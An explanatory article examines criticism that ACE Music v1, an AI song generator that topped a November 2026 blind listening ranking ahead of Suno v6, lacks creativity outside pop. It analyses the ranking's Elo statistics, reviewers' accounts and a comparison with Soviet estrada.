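# Criticism of ACE Music v1's creativity outside pop music

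## ACE Music v1 and the dispute over its songs

ACE Music v1 is an AI song generator that turns a written description, or prompt, into a finished recording with singing and accompaniment. It is made by Timedomain, a Chinese company that goes by the name ACE. In November 2026 the model took first place in a ranking of AI vocal music by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Suno v6, the flagship model of the best-known company in the field, came second. The ranking is based on listening tests in which people choose between songs made from the same prompt without knowing which model made each one. Some reviewers then objected that clear singing and a firm song structure win such tests, and that ACE Music v1 does poorly when a prompt asks for something other than pop.

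*全球AI音乐榜第一易主！中国黑马首次上榜就干翻Suno* (2026), a hands-on review by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (also known as QbitAI), describes the product in detail. The ACE Music website has two modes. In "inspiration" mode the user types what they would like to hear, hums a tune, plays a few notes on a keyboard, or uploads a picture or video for the model to set to music. In "custom" mode the user can write the lyrics or have an AI assistant draft them, pick a style, and set the melody and chords. Each request produces two songs, usually in under a minute. A free account covers ten songs a day, or five requests. For $9.90 a month, a subscriber gets up to 500 songs and may download them and use them commercially.

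ACE Music v1 produces two songs per request, so a review depends on which one the reviewer judges. The reviewer at 量子位 judged the model on the better-sounding song of each pair. Most people using the product would also keep the better song, but this makes the model look stronger, and a critic who wrote about the weaker songs could reach quite a different opinion.

### The company and its similar names

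Timedomain dates from 2018 and has worked on singing synthesis, software that sings when given notes and words, from the start. The columnist in DoNews' *反超Suno，“中国黑马”登顶全球AI音乐榜* cites a company database for the date and treats this background as the main reason for the model's success with voices. The company's first consumer product, a 2019 app of virtual singers, reached about 200,000 daily users. According to 量子位, outside pressure forced it offline. 硅星人's *融了4000万美金的AI音乐产品，做出的歌到底啥样？*, a company profile from 5 October 2026, gives a gentler account, in which the team turned to professional musicians after noticing that they had the clearer need.

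Those musicians got ACE Studio, a desktop program. Sound On Sound's *ACE Studio 2.0 from Timedomain* describes how users create vocal and instrumental parts from note data, lyrics and written descriptions, without recording equipment. In its review of version 2, the magazine still considered synthetic singing the main feature, although the program had grown towards a complete music studio. 硅星人 reported that ACE Studio had 100,000 paying users, $2 million in monthly revenue and a new funding round of nearly $40 million.

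Work on a model that generates whole songs began in March 2025. Guo Jing, the founder and chief executive, has said his greatest regret of these years is not starting sooner. 量子位 and DoNews credit the team with reaching the top in 18 months, though March 2025 to November 2026 is 20 months.

The company also had an unusual kind of training material. With users' permission, it records what musicians in ACE Studio keep, delete and change, and which of two generated songs they prefer. 硅星人 counted about 3 million editing records and 500,000 sets of preferences, and reported that the company uses such data to train its in-house model, then called ACEx. ACEx may be an earlier name for ACE Music v1, but neither outlet says so explicitly. People in a blind listening test also choose between songs, so this training closely resembles the test. That would help explain a high rank, but it would not show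 that the songs are formulaic, since musicians at work may well prefer the less predictable version.

ACE-Step is also different from ACE Music v1, though many web pages confuse the two. It is a family of open models that anyone can download and run. The company published the code and model for the first version, *ACE-Step* (2025), on 6 May 2025. Its successor, *ACE-Step 1.5*, needs less than four gigabytes of graphics memory, so it works on an ordinary home computer, and users can adapt it to their own style with a few songs. 量子位 lists both as the company's open-source work, separate from the ACE Music product.

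ACE Music v1 is easily confused with ACE-Step 1.5. On *acestep v15 xl sft*, the hosting company DeepInfra's page for ACE-Step 1.5, the first link under the model's name reads "ACEMusic". But the models' speeds suggest they are different systems, if ACEx is the forerunner of ACE Music v1. *ACE-Step 1.5* gives a time of under two seconds for a full song on an A100, a data-centre chip, while 硅星人 reported about 30 seconds for a four-minute song from ACEx on the same chip. Anyone collecting complaints about ACE Music v1 therefore has to check which model the complainer used, because a dull song from ACE-Step is not evidence about ACE Music v1.

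### November 2026

Suno had released the rival model, v6, two months earlier, on 9 September 2026. Suno says more than 100 million people have used its service. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* reported that the company trained v6 on licensed Warner music and data from Suno's users. Suno also released v6-mini, a free version, and v6-wild, a less predictable version for people who want to experiment.

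ACE Music v1 first entered the Artificial Analysis vocal ranking in November, 16 points ahead of Suno v6. According to 量子位, no model had previously beaten Suno's newest flagship there. Earlier claims to have overtaken Suno relied on comparisons with older Suno versions or on companies' internal tests.

The technology news site Decrypt reviewed the model on 11 November. 量子位 published its hands-on review on 15 November. Its reviewer was enthusiastic about nearly everything but thought the singing in Chinese could be improved. The column on DoNews appeared on 18 November. A Russian reviewer likened the model's songs to estrada, the officially approved popular stage music of the Soviet Union.

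The two Chinese articles supporting the model overlap so heavily that they should count as roughly one source on the company's history and technology. Several sentences are almost identical, including the explanation of how the model writes a score before it makes any audio and a line describing the team as musicians who do AI and AI people who play music. Either the columnist borrowed from 量子位 or both writers worked from the same company material.

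The column is also the weaker of the two. The columnist writes that Suno raised $5.4 billion, but Axios gives that figure as the company's valuation. The columnist also denies that luck explains ACE Music v1's win, then later attributes it partly to chance because the lead is so small. ACE Music v1 won on music with vocals, but the columnist usefully adds that Suno v6 kept first place in the separate ranking for instrumental music.

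### What the critics claim

The criticism combines four claims:

1. The diction is clear, meaning that listeners can easily understand the sung words.
2. The song structure is rigid.
3. Clear diction and firm structure are what win rankings.
4. The songs fail once a prompt leaves the pop formula, the common pattern of verses and a repeated chorus with a steady beat, familiar chords and a lead voice.

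Clear diction is the least controversial of these claims, and it is easy to check by playing the songs to people and counting the words they get wrong. The reviewer at 量子位 tried a rap with dense Chinese lyrics, which are hard to follow even from a human performer, and found the words quite clear. The same reviewer admitted being a poor judge of the songs in foreign languages, where mistakes would be harder to notice.

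Rigid structure is harder to establish, partly because some songs benefit from it. A person who asks for a radio single wants the chorus to return. The criticism holds only if the chorus often returns when the prompt gives no reason for it. Because a generator produces a different result each time, a fair test needs several songs from each prompt and a wide range of prompts.

The critics' claim about rankings is causal, and it is the hardest of their claims to support. Even if the singing is clear and the structure is firm, listeners might have chosen the songs for some other reason, such as the tone of the voice or the balance of the instruments, and votes don't record reasons. The reviewer at 量子位 compared three pairs of songs from ACE Music v1 and Suno and preferred ACE Music v1's voices, especially in a K-pop song, for their clear pronunciation, bright tone and natural breathing. To the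 reviewer, Suno's singers seemed to have an electronic film over them. This is only one listener, who knew which model was which when writing up the result, but the review shows how a preference for the singing can involve more than diction.

How much failure outside pop counts against ACE Music v1 depends largely on how Suno v6 responds to the same unusual prompt. If Suno v6 falls back on the same verses and choruses, the weakness is common to song generators and is no reason to rank ACE Music v1 lower. If Suno v6 handles the prompt well and ACE Music v1 doesn't, the critics have found a weakness that the vocal ranking didn't capture. A review that tests only one of the two models can't show which is the case.

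### Quality, adherence and originality

"Creativity" is ambiguous in this dispute because a song can fail in three separate ways. Sound quality is whether the voice is clean, the instruments are balanced and the audio is free of digital noise. Prompt adherence is how closely the song matches the prompt. Originality is how far the song departs from familiar patterns.

In a hypothetical example, two generators receive the prompt "A lullaby with five beats to the bar, for one low voice and a bowed saw, with no chorus." The first produces a piano ballad with four beats to the bar and a chorus that occurs three times. The sound quality is excellent and every word is clear, but the song is unoriginal and misses most of the prompt. The second follows the prompt closely, with five beats to the bar, a low voice, a bowed saw and no chorus, but the sound quality is poor, with a crackling voice and half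 the words lost. In a quick comparison, many listeners would understandably pick the piano ballad.

A clean recording that did everything the prompt asked would score well on both quality and adherence, even if its melody could have come from any book of folk lullabies. Most of what was unusual about it, the saw and the odd rhythm, would have come from the person who wrote the prompt, and the generator would have contributed very little that was new.

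A reviewer who finds that ACE Music v1 does badly outside pop may have found a fault in adherence, sound quality or originality. If the model turns the lullaby into a piano ballad, the fault is in adherence, even though the reviewer will probably experience it as a lack of imagination. If the saw sounds like a faulty synthesizer, the fault is in sound quality. The fault is in originality only when the prompt left room for something unexpected and the model produced something familiar instead. Ordinary pop prompts leave little such room. Someone who requests a cheerful summer song with a big chorus has asked for the formula, so a formulaic song meets the request.

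Suno's product range reflects part of this distinction. In *Introducing v6*, Shulman (2026) presents v6 as the reliable, precise model for people who know what they want, and v6-wild as the model for unexpected results. Mikey Shulman is Suno's chief executive, so this is marketing, but it means the company saw a reason to sell polish and surprise separately.

M-A-P's *YuE2* (2026) offers limited outside evidence on how Suno v6 and v6-wild compare. It presents an open song model from a research group whose partners include ACE Studio, and tests it against other systems on 192 prompts. Suno v6 scored 6.56 for song quality and v6-wild scored 6.42. The exact figures should be treated with caution because the group was promoting its own model and the gap is small. The comparison also covers production quality and how well each song matches the prompt, but it doesn't measure originality, so it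 leaves open whether v6-wild's songs were more inventive.

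## What the blind listening ranking measured

Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes the procedure used for both the vocal and instrumental rankings. Some details of that procedure limit what first place can show about ACE Music v1.

### From a prompt to a vote

Most of the prompts come from a fixed set that the firm assembled to cover a range of musical styles. Users can suggest others of 25 to 200 characters, which the firm reviews before adding. That is enough room for an unusual request, such as the 88-character lullaby prompt in the earlier example, but not for a detailed plan for a song that changes from section to section. The methodology doesn't include the number of prompts that are this unusual.

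Each model makes one track per prompt, about three minutes long. In the vocal ranking, the model also writes the lyrics because Artificial Analysis supplies none, so listeners judge the words as well as the singing. A reviewer who types their own lyrics into the ACE Music website is testing a slightly different task. The ranking also uses only one attempt, while website users can keep the better of two.

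Artificial Analysis adjusts all the tracks to about the same loudness, since people tend to favour the louder of two recordings, and converts them to the same file format. It does not change the dynamics or tone of the tracks. In each blind comparison, the evaluator must play at least ten seconds of both tracks before voting.

Hiding the names matters because labels can greatly change which music listeners prefer. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), researchers gave some participants correct labels for human and AI music and gave others swapped labels. The AI-made calm music was preferred by 41% of participants with correct labels and 72% of those with swapped labels. The same kind of influence can affect a reviewer who knows which song came from ACE Music v1, but not the ranking's evaluators.

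Anyone can vote on the firm's website, but only votes from what it calls "validated private evaluators" count towards the scores. The methodology doesn't give these evaluators' number, languages or musical training. This gap matters in a dispute about taste, because a panel of jazz musicians and a panel of people who mostly listen to chart music could judge the same songs differently.

The evaluators also answer only one question, which track they prefer, so a vote doesn't separate a song's appeal from its match to the prompt. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025) measured the two separately, with 7,800 questions about which of two ten-second clips people preferred and another 7,800 about how well the clips matched their descriptions. A model that makes attractive songs but ignores the prompt would score well on the first set and badly on the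 second. Artificial Analysis has no separate score for matching the prompt, and neither ranking includes a question about originality.

The choice of prompts could matter as much as the choice of question. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate academic platform where visitors write their own prompts and vote on the results. Visitors make requests that no curator would think of, but the mix depends on who visits. A fixed set of prompts is easier to repeat, but its curators decide how much of the test lies outside pop.

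### How votes become scores

Artificial Analysis uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons, because a simple count of wins would be unfair to music generators that faced stronger opponents. The model assigns each generator a single strength. The chance that generator A beats generator B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, and the firm's software looks for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. A win over a strong rival counts for more than a win over a weak one. Two generators can also end up far apart in the ranking even if few people have heard them side by side, because both have faced the same other opponents.

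The firm then converts the strengths into Elo scores, a type of rating from chess in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one side will win. Only the gaps matter, so the firm has to fix one model's score as a reference point. In the vocal ranking, it sets MiniMax Music 3.0 at 1000.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* listed 13 models on 3 November 2026, shortly before ACE Music v1 appeared. Suno v6 led with a score of 1144 from 3,037 votes, with a 95% margin of error of ±18 points. Suno v6-mini followed with 1132, and the lowest score was 964. The list did not include Suno's experimental model, Suno v6-wild, so ACE Music v1's main competitor was the more polished Suno v6.

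量子位 and DoNews both report the scores after ACE Music v1 joined: 1160 for ACE Music v1 and 1144 for Suno v6. Neither gives ACE Music v1's margin of error or number of votes. DoNews also reports that Suno v6 was first on the instrumental list with 1148, but doesn't give ACE Music v1's position there. ACE Music v1 may have ranked lower, or it may not have been on the list, since Artificial Analysis shows a model only after it has received a minimum number of votes. The two rankings have separate scales, so Suno v6's 1148 isn't comparable to ACE Music v1's 1160.

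DoNews also overstates Suno's lead, at least for instrumental music, when it says Suno has dominated the ranking for three years in a row. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* gave Mureka V9, a rival company's model, a score of 1177 and Suno V5.5 a score of 1171, with margins of error wide enough that either could have been first. Those scores came from users' votes, not from the private evaluators behind the November scores.

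### What a lead of 16 points means

On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The expected win rate for a model that leads by 16 points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−16/400)) ≈ 0.523

or about 52.3%. If listeners compared the two models on 100 prompts, they would be expected to choose ACE Music v1 about 52 times and Suno v6 about 48 times. The distance to the middle of the table is much larger. Against MiniMax Music 3.0, the same formula gives ACE Music v1 a win rate of about 72% and Suno v6 about 70%.

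Artificial Analysis calls its scale "Elo-like" without stating that it uses 400 points, but its margins of error suggest that it does. With 13 models, about 3,000 votes per model and evenly spread pairings, a 400-point scale should produce a margin of roughly 17 points, close to the published 18. An 800-point scale would roughly double the margin.

These margins also make the lead uncertain. Suno v6's margin of 18 points applies to its distance from the reference model, but the distance between any two models with similar numbers of votes has about the same margin. If ACE Music v1 also had around 3,000 votes, its true lead could be anywhere from minus 2 to 34 points. A small real lead would still be the best guess, but the evidence for it would fall just short of the usual 95% standard. As a newcomer, ACE Music v1 may well have had fewer votes, and with 1,000 the margin would be about 25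 points.

Other models on the list of 3 November were in the same position. Lyria 3 Pro was 15 points behind fourth-placed Mureka V9, but Artificial Analysis still gave it a possible rank as high as fourth. Since October 2026, the firm's music ranking has accounted for the uncertainty in every other model's score, which makes these ranges more realistic than before. They may still be slightly too narrow. Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, which covers a sister ranking that uses the same rating method, warns that its margins treat every vote as independent. Hundreds of votes from one evaluator who loves bright female voices are not hundreds of separate pieces of evidence.

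It would take about 1,800 direct comparisons between ACE Music v1 and Suno v6 to distinguish a 52.3% win rate from an even split with 95% confidence, and a test of that size would still miss a real preference this small about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 3,700. Suno v6 had some 3,000 votes against 12 rivals in early November, or around 250 against each if the pairings were even. The 52.3% is therefore mostly an inference from how the two models did against the other models. Nobody has reported how often listeners chose each model when they heard the two side by side.

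### How the ranking and the critics could both be right

The Bradley-Terry model gives each generator one strength for all prompts. Critics complain that ACE Music v1's strength changes with the prompt, which an overall score may not show at all.

Suppose that 80% of the prompts ask for conventional pop. ACE Music v1 wins 56% of those against Suno v6, and only 37.5% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but over 1,000 votes they give exactly the overall result that the November scores predict:

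| Type of prompt | Votes | ACE Music v1 wins | Suno v6 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional pop | 800 | 448 (56%) | 352 |
| Everything else | 200 | 75 (37.5%) | 125 |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 523 (52.3%) | 477 |

On the Elo scale, the imaginary ACE Music v1 would be about 42 points ahead of Suno v6 on pop and 89 points behind on everything else. It would be the better choice for someone who only wanted pop songs, but not for someone who wanted chamber music with a narrator. If half the prompts had been for pop, the same two models would have finished with Suno v6 ahead by 53% to 47%.

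The example shows only that the two positions are compatible. A model that wins 52.3% of the time on every kind of prompt would get the same overall score, as would one that does worse on pop and better outside it, so the score can't distinguish between these cases.

Artificial Analysis gives every prompt one genre tag, such as pop, hip-hop, electronic, classical or jazz, and publishes separate scores for a genre once it has enough votes. A reader could use ACE Music v1's scores by genre to check part of the criticism of its creativity outside pop, but 量子位 and DoNews report only its overall score.

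The precision of genre scores depends on the number of votes behind them. An 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference between two models within one genre, at the 5% significance level, requires about 190 direct comparisons. If two models have been compared only 250 times across all genres, no single genre is likely to have that many. Genre scores are more precise than these direct comparisons because they also use votes against other models. If a genre had 600 of a model's 3,000 votes, its score would have a margin of error of about 40 points, small enough to detect the 89-point deficit in the example. With only 150 votes, the margin would be around 80 points, and even a serious weakness could be mistaken for chance.

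Genre tags also only roughly match what the critics mean. A prompt tagged as jazz may ask for a familiar standard with verses and a returning chorus, and one tagged as pop may ask for a song with no chorus and a beat that keeps changing. Testing the criticism properly would require sorting the prompts by how far they depart from the pop formula, whatever their genre.

### Do clear diction and firm structure win votes?

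The test's rules cast some doubt on the idea that a firm structure wins votes, because evaluators can choose after hearing ten seconds of each track. That is rarely long enough to hear one chorus, let alone its return, and the singing may not have started. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish how long evaluators listen, and many may play the whole song. If most stop early, the sound of the voice and the opening bars must decide far more votes than the structure does.

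Some listening tests instruct participants to favour conventional songs. *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) asked participants which of two recordings was more musical, and defined this as how "conventionally musical" it was. Music that sounded abstract or chaotic counted as bad. A daring piece would lose under those rules even if the listener enjoyed it. Artificial Analysis' evaluators choose what they prefer, so any bias towards convention in its ranking has to come from their taste or from the prompts.

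Listeners can rate structure separately. For *JAM* (2025), which presents a small song generator, annotators heard five models' versions of ten sets of lyrics and rated each song from 1 to 5 for audio quality, enjoyment, musicality and clarity of structure. They did not see the lyrics or the requested style. Ratings like these could show whether people enjoy clearly structured songs more. But a link between the structure and enjoyment ratings wouldn't establish that structure caused the enjoyment, because there were only 50 songs and better models probably do better on everything.

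Other evidence that listeners care about voices is mostly indirect. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), people tried to tell human songs from AI ones and explained their decisions. Several mentioned pronunciation, intonation or noise at the ends of words, which supports the idea that listeners notice diction. But they were looking for signs of AI, not choosing a favourite, and some of their comments suggest that originality mattered to them too. One person took a song to be human because it sounded less like other songs, and another thought that two sets of lyrics came from AI because they resembled "the more average pop songs ever created".

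Listeners may vote for a song partly because it sounds human. Of the 34 people in *Understanding Listener Perceptions* who preferred the AI-made calm music, 32 believed that a human had composed it, though about 77% of all participants made the same mistake about that music. People could also be assuming that music they like is human-made, rather than liking it because it sounds human. A natural voice is an obvious way to make a song seem human, so if sounding human does attract votes, ACE's background in synthetic singing would help it.

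Software that predicts listeners' choices is less accurate for tracks with singing. *APEX* (2026) tests a system that estimates the aesthetic qualities of AI-generated music from the audio and uses them to predict which of two tracks people preferred. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.686 for instrumental tracks and 0.560 for vocal ones. The researchers attribute the gap to flaws in AI singing that their audio measurements capture poorly. That fits the idea that small details of the voice decide many votes, but a score so close to chance is weak support for any theory of what listeners want.

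Older research helps little here. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), for example, covers only instrumental excerpts, partly because good AI singing was hard to obtain when the researchers prepared the excerpts. They caution that the results may not apply to vocal music.

The critics' general suspicion has a precedent in chatbot rankings, which also rely on votes between two anonymous answers. According to the explainer *chatbot arena*, researchers found that longer answers won disproportionately often and that some styles won regardless of quality. Weaknesses in particular categories also showed up in the same vote records. Clear diction could win votes for songs as length does for answers, although it is a real virtue in a song, while extra length often doesn't improve an answer.

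None of these studies separates diction and structure from everything else that makes a song appealing. An experiment could do so by editing finished songs and asking listeners to choose between two versions after hearing both to the end. In one set, researchers would blur the consonants in one copy and leave the melody, voice and accompaniment unchanged. In a second set, they would keep the singing but replace the returning chorus with new material of similar quality. If listeners strongly preferred the clear copy but had no preference for the repeated chorus, the critics would be right about diction and wrong about structure.

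## The critical reviews and the comparison with Soviet estrada

The criticism of ACE Music v1's creativity comes from reviewers' descriptions of some songs they listened to. The most important reviews are a mixed one in Decrypt and a Russian one that includes the comparison with Soviet estrada.

### Decrypt's mixed review

Jose Antonio Lanz reviewed the model for Decrypt under a headline that calls it better than Suno. The review's summary praises the natural vocals and song structure but adds that niche genres remain a challenge.

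That last remark is the closest the review comes to the critics' claim that the model fails outside the pop formula, but a niche genre can follow that formula closely. Few people ask for sea shanties, yet a shanty has a steady beat, simple chords and a repeated chorus. A piano ballad with no chorus and a drifting tempo breaks the formula, though many listeners would still call it pop. If Lanz had trouble with genres like the shanty, the model's weakness may be unfamiliar sounds, and it might still handle unfamiliar forms well.

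It is also unclear from the remark what kind of fault he heard. Suppose someone asks for Tuvan throat singing, in which one singer produces a low drone and a high whistle at the same time. The model might return an ordinary pop voice, which is a failure of prompt adherence, or an attempt at throat singing with audible digital noise, which is a failure of sound quality. A lack of originality is the least likely fault, because someone who names a genre usually wants its conventions.

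Lanz and the harsher critics could be describing the same songs when he praises their structure and they call it rigid. Which description fits depends on what the prompts asked for, and the summary includes neither the prompts nor the genres. His praise for natural vocals fits the general view that the singing is good, but it is not quite the same as the claim about diction, since a voice can sound human and still be hard to understand.

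The headline implies that Lanz compared ACE Music v1 with Suno in some way, but not that Suno v6 received the same niche prompts.

The Chinese coverage adds little to the case against the model. 量子位 found its voices more natural than Suno's, and DoNews questioned its small lead over Suno v6, not its creativity. Other critical reviews may well exist, especially on forums and in private channels.

### What estrada was

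The original Russian review is not available, so its author, outlet and prompts are unknown, as are the number and language of the songs. Only the comparison remains, and readers need some idea of estrada to judge it.

The word "estrada" originally meant a raised platform. In Russian it came to cover anything performed on a variety stage, including songs, comedy and circus-style acts. The Soviet state ran the profession. Singers worked for official concert organisations, and committees graded them and set their fees by grade. Artistic councils listened to new programmes before the public did, and censors checked the lyrics. From 1964 a single state company, Melodiya, released almost all the country's records.

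Many of the leading singers had conservatory or theatre training. Muslim Magomayev, one of the biggest stars of the 1960s and 1970s, was a baritone who also sang opera. Singers typically had a full, steady voice and pronounced the words carefully, often over a large orchestra of strings, brass and a rhythm section. Most songs alternated verses with a refrain, and many built up to a grand final chorus.

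Some of this music was unpredictable despite official approval. In 1976 Melodiya released David Tukhmanov's *По волне моей памяти* ("On the Wave of My Memory"), an album that set poems by Sappho, Baudelaire and others to something close to progressive rock. Eduard Khil's best-known performance, which became an internet joke in 2010 as "Trololo", has no words. "Like estrada" is a poor synonym for "unoriginal", though people often use it that way in conversation.

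Russians also still use the word "estrada" for today's pop stage. In RT's *Продюсер Рудченко* (2026), the producer and music critic Pavel Rudchenko uses it this way when he predicts that AI content on the estrada will dwindle because listeners are tired of it. A Russian who compares a song to estrada may only mean that it sounds like mainstream pop, but "Soviet estrada" refers to a particular period and way of singing.

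### What the comparison can mean

The comparison with Soviet estrada could fairly refer to the voice, diction and song form, all of which a listener can hear in a generated song. The diction and form also match the critics' claims about clear words and rigid structure. The comparison could refer to the arrangement too, if the songs had sweeping strings and brass. An orchestra would be a fault only if the prompt had asked for something else, and a serious one if it had asked for two guitars.

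Official approval can only be a metaphor here. A Soviet council could stop a song because of its politics, while the panel of evaluators who rank the model only choose which of two recordings they prefer. A critic might still argue that a model trained on users' preferences, and then ranked by evaluators, learns to make songs that no committee would reject. This argument has some merit, since both systems favour songs that a group of listeners accepts. It is unclear whether the Russian reviewer had any of this in mind.

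Without the prompts, it's unclear whether the resemblance was a failure. If the reviewer asked for a patriotic ballad in the style of 1970, a song that sounded like Soviet estrada was exactly right. If the reviewer asked for noise rock, the model failed to follow the prompt. A prompt that left the style open would be the most interesting case, because the result would show the model's default style.

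The comparison also depends on the listener's background. Much musical theatre has a trained voice, careful words, an orchestra and a returning chorus too, so a British reviewer might have heard the same song and thought of the West End. The comparison records one person's impression of a style, and it can't show how often the model produces that style or whether Suno v6 does so less often.

Researchers could test the reviewer's comparison with Soviet estrada fairly easily. They would give ACE Music v1 and Suno v6 the same Russian prompts, none of which mentioned estrada, and play the songs to Russian listeners without naming the models. The listeners would pick a style and a decade for each song from a list. If they chose Soviet estrada for 40 of 100 songs from ACE Music v1 and 10 of 100 from Suno v6, the reviewer would have noticed a real difference between the models. If the two numbers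 were about the same, the reviewer would have described a tendency that both models share, or perhaps just the effect of clearly sung Russian.

### Russian complaints about AI music in general

Several Russian musicians criticised AI songs in the months before ACE Music v1 entered the ranking, though they weren't discussing this model and their complaints differ. Алешин (2026), in *Газманов раскритиковал музыку, созданную с помощью ИИ*, quotes the singer and composer Oleg Gazmanov, who objects that AI stresses the wrong part of a word and that introductions, guitars and voices now all sound alike. The singer Larisa Dolina, in МУЗ-ТВ's *Лариса Долина раскритиковала создание песен с помощью ИИ*, hears precise, "mathematical" singing with no heart in it. The composer Sergei Revtov makes nearly the opposite complaint about form. RT's *Композитор Ревтов сравнил песни нейросетей с пазлом из разных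 треков* (2026) reports that he compares AI songs to a puzzle made from pieces of different compositions, often without a unifying line or any development.

The claim about diction leaves out stress, which Gazmanov raises. Stress can change the meaning of a Russian word. *Zamok* means "castle" when the first syllable is stressed and "lock" when the second is, so a generator could sing every consonant clearly and still sing the wrong word. Gazmanov accepts that poets sometimes shift the stress on purpose, but only when it serves the image or the thought. A test of ACE Music v1's diction in Russian would therefore need listeners who check the stress as well as the sounds. Frequent stress mistakes would weaken the comparison with estrada, whose singers took such care over their words.

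Revtov's complaint is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI songs are too rigid. The generators he heard may have been worse at structure than ACE Music v1. A song can also be both rigid and shapeless, if its chorus returns exactly on time but nothing in the verses leads up to it. Critics who called such a song rigid or shapeless would be reacting to the same lack of development.

Machine-made music used to attract people for the opposite reason. In her column *Почему нам нравится ИИ-музыка и куда это нас приведёт*, the musicologist Anna Vilenskaya recalls that composers once turned to chance and machines for music that sounded exotic and unpredictable. Marcel Duchamp had a performer shuffle cards with notes on them, and John Cage chose notes by tossing coins. Vilenskaya is also fond of the *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet that two scientists produced with a computer in 1956. Its notes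 sound more or less normal to her from moment to moment, but the overall form has hardly any logic, which she finds charming.

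## Reviewers who reached a different view

The reviewer at 量子位 gave ACE Music v1 several unusual requests and liked all the results. The article also compares the model with Suno v6 on three prompts, which makes it the most detailed favourable hands-on account of ACE Music v1.

### Three pairs of songs

The article opens with a game in which readers hear three pairs of songs. Each pair comes from a single prompt, with one song by each model, and readers learn which model made which song only after the third pair. The genres are, in order, math rock (rock with frequent changes of metre), K-pop, and roots reggae (a 1970s Jamaican style with a heavy bass and a relaxed rhythm).

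Only the math rock prompt is clearly outside the pop formula. Roots reggae sounds unlike most chart music, but it usually has a steady beat, simple chords and a refrain.

The reviewer preferred ACE Music v1 only for its voices, most strongly in the K-pop song. The math rock pair comes closest to testing the critics' claim, but the reviewer doesn't say which song was better or whether the metre actually changed in either, which a listener could check by tapping along. The pair therefore provides no evidence for or against the claim.

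The K-pop voice also reminded the reviewer of "a few old acquaintances", apparently meaning singers they already knew. The reviewer meant this as praise, though a critic could take it as a sign of imitation.

The two models were closer than the verdict on voices suggests. The reviewer admits to struggling over the choice several times and tells readers that no preference is wrong, which is about what one would expect given the models' nearly equal scores.

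The article doesn't say who generated the six songs or how many attempts each model had. The reviewer describes going to the ACE Music website only after the comparison, so the songs may have come from somewhere else. If someone had picked the best of ten songs from one model and the first song from the other, listeners couldn't have detected it. There is no sign that this happened, but a fair comparison needs the same selection rule for both models.

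Readers listened without knowing the models' names, but the reviewer doesn't claim to have done the same. The reviewer's statement that the game nearly reproduces the logic of the Artificial Analysis ranking is true for readers, but 量子位 reports no votes from them. Even 10,000 votes would cover only six songs. They would show precisely which of the two K-pop songs people preferred, but would be much weaker evidence of which model makes better K-pop, because each model would produce a different song next time.

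The choice of comparison also matters. Suno v6 was the natural one for K-pop, but v6-wild might have been more interesting for math rock, at least to a reader who cares about originality.

### Four rounds without Suno

The reviewer then tried ACE Music v1 alone to see what someone with no knowledge of music theory or arranging could do with it. None of the four rounds included a Suno song for comparison, and the reviewer always knew what they had asked for.

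In the first round, the reviewer tested foreign styles with a song in English, an anime theme and a samba. They described each style only roughly, let the AI assistant write the lyrics and kept the better of the two songs from each request. They found the styles distinct and could tell where each song came from almost as soon as the singing began. Later Thai, Singaporean and Indonesian songs also sounded right to them, though they admitted to being a poor judge of these.

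That is a serious limitation. A song can have convincing samba drums and still contain vowels that would make a Brazilian wince.

In the second round, the reviewer asked for background music for a restaurant. The result sounded so familiar that they wondered whether they had heard it in a clothes shop. This unflattering remark is the closest thing in the review to a judgement on originality. But restaurant owners usually want music that customers barely notice, so the model may have done exactly what was asked. The reviewer was satisfied and recommended such tracks for advertisements and travel videos.

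The third round is the one that contradicts the critics. The reviewer reasoned that anyone can sing pop and deliberately chose styles that they expected AI to know less well:

- A piece for little-known African instruments had a rhythm that made the reviewer sway, and they thought it would be good music to write to.
- An avant-garde psychedelic space rock track, entirely instrumental, brought early Pink Floyd to mind.
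- A sacred choir began with low voices and gradually spread into a full chorus. The reviewer found it so solemn that they joked about feeling purified.

This round directly contradicts Decrypt's remark that niche genres remain a challenge. It also seems to weaken the wider claim that the songs fail outside the pop formula, because none of these styles depends on verses, a catchy chorus and a lead singer.

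The praise, though, is mostly for mood and a recognisable style. A new track that recalls Pink Floyd's 1960s records probably fits the request well, but the resemblance is not evidence of originality. Many people who ask for space rock would still be delighted with it.

People also recognise a style more easily after typing its name. The reviewer doesn't identify the African instruments or their region, so readers can't tell whether the piece followed a real tradition or was pleasant percussion with no particular origin. Someone who plays the kora, a West African harp, could judge a kora piece far better than a general technology reviewer.

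Two of the three pieces have no singing, so the choir was the only unusual request in this round that tested ACE's speciality. A choir tests voices well but isn't much of a test of diction, since listeners often can't make out the words of sacred choral music even when people sing it.

The last round, in Chinese, began with a Hong Kong-style pop song that ACE had published as a showcase. The reviewer enjoyed its old-fashioned voice, but a company's own showcase is poor evidence of what its model normally produces. The reviewer then requested the dense rap whose words came out clearly. It was about a current internet joke and became catchy at the hook, its short repeated phrase.

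The rap supports the critics' view that the diction is good, although a listener who already knows the words hears them more easily.

Although the rap was clear, the reviewer concluded that the Chinese songs lagged behind the foreign-language ones. Both can be true because a voice can pronounce every word and still sound artificial. The reviewer blames industry-wide problems, including a shortage of good singing data and the difficulty of matching lyrics to a voice. Chinese adds another problem because a syllable's pitch helps determine its meaning.

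A simpler explanation for the gap is that the reviewer notices faults best in Chinese, so a model equally flawed in every language would still seem worst in Chinese. A Russian reviewer might be harder on songs in Russian for the same reason.

### What one listener can establish

One good non-pop song is enough to refute the claim that ACE Music v1 always fails outside pop. 量子位 includes the songs in its article, so readers can judge whether the choir or the space rock succeeds, which is an advantage over a review that only describes the music.

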